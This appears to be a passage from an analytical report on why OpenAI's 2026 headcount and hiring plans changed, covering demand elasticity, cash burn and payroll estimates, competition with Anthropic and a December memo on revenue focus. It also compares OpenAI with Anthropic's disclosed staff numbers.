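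Economists describe the same condition using the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price or cost. If output per employee rises by a factor of A and demand has a constant elasticity e, the amount of work rises by a factor of A^e and staff changes by a factor of A^(e − 1). Staff grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The elasticity is about 0.45 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

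OpenAI's managers talk as if the company were in the second case. Tang said OpenAI could not match its ambitions even with faster work. In a September essay for OpenAI, Friar wrote that better models let a business enter markets it could not previously serve at a profit, and she cited the company's research team as an example of more work becoming worth doing. She was also promoting OpenAI's products. Nobody has published an estimate of the elasticity for the company.

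A serious objection is that agents might do the extra work by themselves. In the example, every 15 customers still need one employee, but if agents could serve the additional 1,400 customers alone, those customers would create no jobs. OpenAI's agents were not yet that independent in October, but as they complete more tasks without help, higher productivity becomes less likely to increase hiring.

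This explanation therefore fits almost any headcount, which makes it hard to test. Staff numbers by department would help, because hiring should slow first where agents can finish the most work and the amount of work is limited. OpenAI has not published those numbers.

### OpenAI's finances at the start of 2026 and in December

OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). Both have grown quickly since then. In the table below, cash burn is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year.

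| | Start of 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | Just over $20 billion | About $50 billion |
| Forecast cash burn for 2026 | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| Computing commitments to 2030 | About $665 billion | About $750 billion |
| Cash and securities | $40 billion | More than $100 billion (end of September) |

The opening revenue figure comes from a January post by Friar, cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) gives the opening figures for commitments and cash. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) gives the cash burn forecasts and the later figures for commitments and cash. The $750 billion figure is an estimate OpenAI made earlier in the year, so the current total may differ.

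OpenAI's new forecast for its 2026 cash burn is 80% higher than its February forecast. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. But OpenAI has lowered its forecast for 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion. The total for the two years has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, which suggests that OpenAI mostly expects to spend the money sooner.

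Revenue is now a more immediate problem. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below internal expectations. The Journal attributed this partly to GPT-6.2's poor reception. OpenAI replied that annualised revenue from its business customers had doubled in the third quarter, but declined to explain how it calculates annualised revenue.

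Despite the stall, OpenAI recently told investors to expect $35 billion in revenue for 2026, about 16% more than its earlier forecast, according to 杨. It seems to have raised its internal targets during the year and then missed them.

The explanation that OpenAI slowed hiring because it was short of cash was strongest in January. With $40 billion in hand and $25 billion of expected burn, OpenAI had enough money for about 19 months. Tangermann cited similar warnings that it could run out within 18 months. On 27 February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, and its plan for 8,000 employees became public about three weeks later. This order is consistent with managers being cautious while money was short and expanding once they had more. But investors rarely commit $110 billion within a month, so Altman probably already expected much of the money when he announced the slowdown.

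The cash explanation fits hiring in the second half of the year less well, because OpenAI was still advertising 830 jobs in October despite spending much faster than planned. Money may become a stronger constraint in 2027. OpenAI is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, and in July it projected that its spending would exceed its income by $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

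### How much slower hiring could save

OpenAI's payroll isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated for 2025. According to Fortune's figures, stock-based pay was about $6 billion, or 18% of the company's $34 billion in costs.

Cash pay is harder to estimate. At the British subsidiary, wages and salaries came to £87.3 million and share awards to £168 million, according to Ingham, so staff received 52p in cash for every pound in shares. If the same ratio held across the company, cash pay was about $3.1 billion and total payroll $9.1 billion, or 27% of costs. The subsidiary may be unrepresentative, because it had only 110 people and a very high average salary. If cash pay elsewhere was half as large relative to shares, payroll was 22% of costs.

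Two other figures support an estimate in this range. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than half of its costs, so payroll must have been less than half. At Anthropic, which has published more detailed accounts, staff made up 26% of combined spending on staff and computing in the first half of 2026.

By this estimate, OpenAI's cash pay in 2025 averaged about $1 million for each of its roughly 3,000 mid-year employees. The March plan would have added 3,500 employees. If they joined at an even pace until the end of December, they would have worked an average of 0.39 years each in 2026.

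| If OpenAI had cancelled all 3,500 additional jobs | Saving in cash pay | Share of forecast cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | 3% |
| 2027 | $3.5 billion | 9% |

A complete halt to hiring would have covered only 7% of the $20 billion by which cash burn in 2026 is exceeding the February forecast, and cancelling half the jobs would have saved half as much. The revenue shortfall is also large compared with payroll. Revenue is running at $50 billion a year, 20% below target. Each month's shortfall is about $1 billion, which would cover the cash pay of 1,000 employees for a year.

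This estimate of the savings is somewhat low because employees also run AI agents, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year per researcher. The 3,500 employees would also have received about $5.3 billion a year in shares at the 2025 average. Paying in shares uses little cash, but it dilutes existing shareholders and increases the losses OpenAI must report when it goes public. A shortage of money could therefore explain some restraint in hiring, but cutting computing costs by a tenth would help OpenAI far more than a dramatic hiring slowdown.

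Payroll also seems to be shrinking as a share of costs. In the first quarter of 2026, stock-based pay was just over $2.3 billion, about 15% of the $15 billion in total costs. In the third quarter, the operating loss was $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives an adjusted loss of about $10.9 billion. If stock-based pay accounts for the whole difference, it was about $2.6 billion, or 11% of costs.

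This would mean that stock-based pay grew by only about 13% between the two quarters, while average headcount grew by more than 50% if OpenAI had 8,000 employees by early October. The difference gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI had already reached 8,000. However, newer staff may have received smaller awards, and the $2.6 billion is the difference between two rounded figures from different newspapers.

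### Competition for business customers

Reports on the March hiring plan cited data from Ramp, a payments company that can see which AI suppliers its business customers pay by card. Companies buying AI for the first time were choosing Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI's 8,000 Hiring Plan in 2026* (2026). OpenAI called the data misleading, saying that large companies do not pay for AI by credit card.

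Ramp's ratio describes new customers, so OpenAI could still have had more customers in total. For example, 1,000 companies might pay OpenAI and 400 might pay Anthropic. If 100 new buyers arrive each month, 75 choose Anthropic and 25 choose OpenAI, and no existing customers leave, Anthropic would need a year to catch up. A five-person start-up also counts the same as a large firm in the ratio, and a bank that pays a $50 million invoice by transfer would not appear in card data.

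OpenAI's objection is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't show that large companies preferred OpenAI. Later results suggest that the Ramp data showed the trend correctly. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter and was nearly $17 billion in the third, compared with about $10 billion at OpenAI.

Competition explains the March plan better than the other three explanations do. OpenAI wanted more salespeople and technical ambassadors, and it launched a services business two months later. Haranas reports that it also hired the head of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes, as part of a push to sell to large companies. OpenAI's sales and marketing costs had already risen from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Most of the 2025 total probably did not go to staff,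 since the 700 people in Lightcap's commercial teams would have cost $2.1 billion even at the company's average pay of about $3 million including shares.

However, if revenue stalled partly because customers like GPT-6.2 less, OpenAI may need better models more urgently than a larger sales force. Competition also gives OpenAI a reason to hire engineers and researchers, which makes this explanation harder to distinguish from general growth. If the explanation is right, sales and deployment should have grown faster than the rest of the company, which could be checked if OpenAI publishes staff numbers by function.

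### Fewer products and a focus on near-term revenue

OpenAI's managers have told staff twice in 2026 to narrow their work. Simo warned about "side quests" in March, around the time OpenAI closed Sora. On 3 December, Greg Brockman sent a memo that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg article. Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, stop chasing measures such as weekly users, and plan around six months instead of two years.

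Time-discounted revenue gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. At a discount rate of 30% a year, for example, $100 million in six months is worth $88 million today (100 ÷ 1.3^0.5), while $130 million in two years is worth only $77 million (130 ÷ 1.3²). A manager who maximises time-discounted revenue would choose the smaller, faster project. The same manager would favour hiring a salesperson who can win customers by the summer over an engineer whose product would take two years.

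The memo could therefore change which people OpenAI hires without changing how many. Brockman made exceptions for some long-term work, including AI drug development and research on reasoning models. There is no mention of a hiring freeze or staff cuts in the reported passages. The memo also came too late to explain any hiring decision before December.

The earlier closures probably had little effect on headcount, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's range of businesses narrowed overall. During 2026 it was developing a custom chip and a consumer device, building an advertising business and selling cybersecurity products. Forlini reported that OpenAI, in its reply to the December report on its revenue, called itself an "increasingly diversified business". A company that closes a video app and starts several larger businesses would normally need more people.

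### Anthropic as a comparison

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best available comparison because it also uses coding agents heavily. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has disclosed its headcount in a public filing.

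Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October, gives a headcount of roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is an increase of 208 people a month, or about 169% a year. If OpenAI did have 8,000 employees in early October, it had grown by about 250 people a month since September 2024, or 110% a year, which is more people per month than Anthropic but a lower percentage rate.

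A company can therefore use coding agents heavily and still hire very fast, at least when its sales are also growing very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, and a year later the company expected it to pass $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). This resembles the worked example in which staff rises because there is much more work to do.

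Anthropic's growth does not show whether agents caused the hiring or had no effect on it. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. At the earlier ratio, its recent revenue would have required about 25,000 employees instead of 5,300. The difference of about 20,000 does not mean that AI replaced that many employees, because a company can serve more customers with the same model by adding chips, even if its employees become no more productive. Epoch AI also notes that revenue per employee depends heavily on the industry.

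Comparing the two companies also helps test the cash explanation. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, a small fraction of OpenAI's, and Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Both companies hired quickly despite this difference, which suggests that losses were not the main influence on their headcounts. Mowshowitz also identified recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, so even a company that wants AI to take over much of its research has kept hiring people.

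Anthropic also slowed its hiring before this growth. In November 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and then deliberately slowed down to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research. His reason, that "talent density beats talent mass", was unrelated to AI doing employees' work. The slowdown was temporary, and Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in the next two years.
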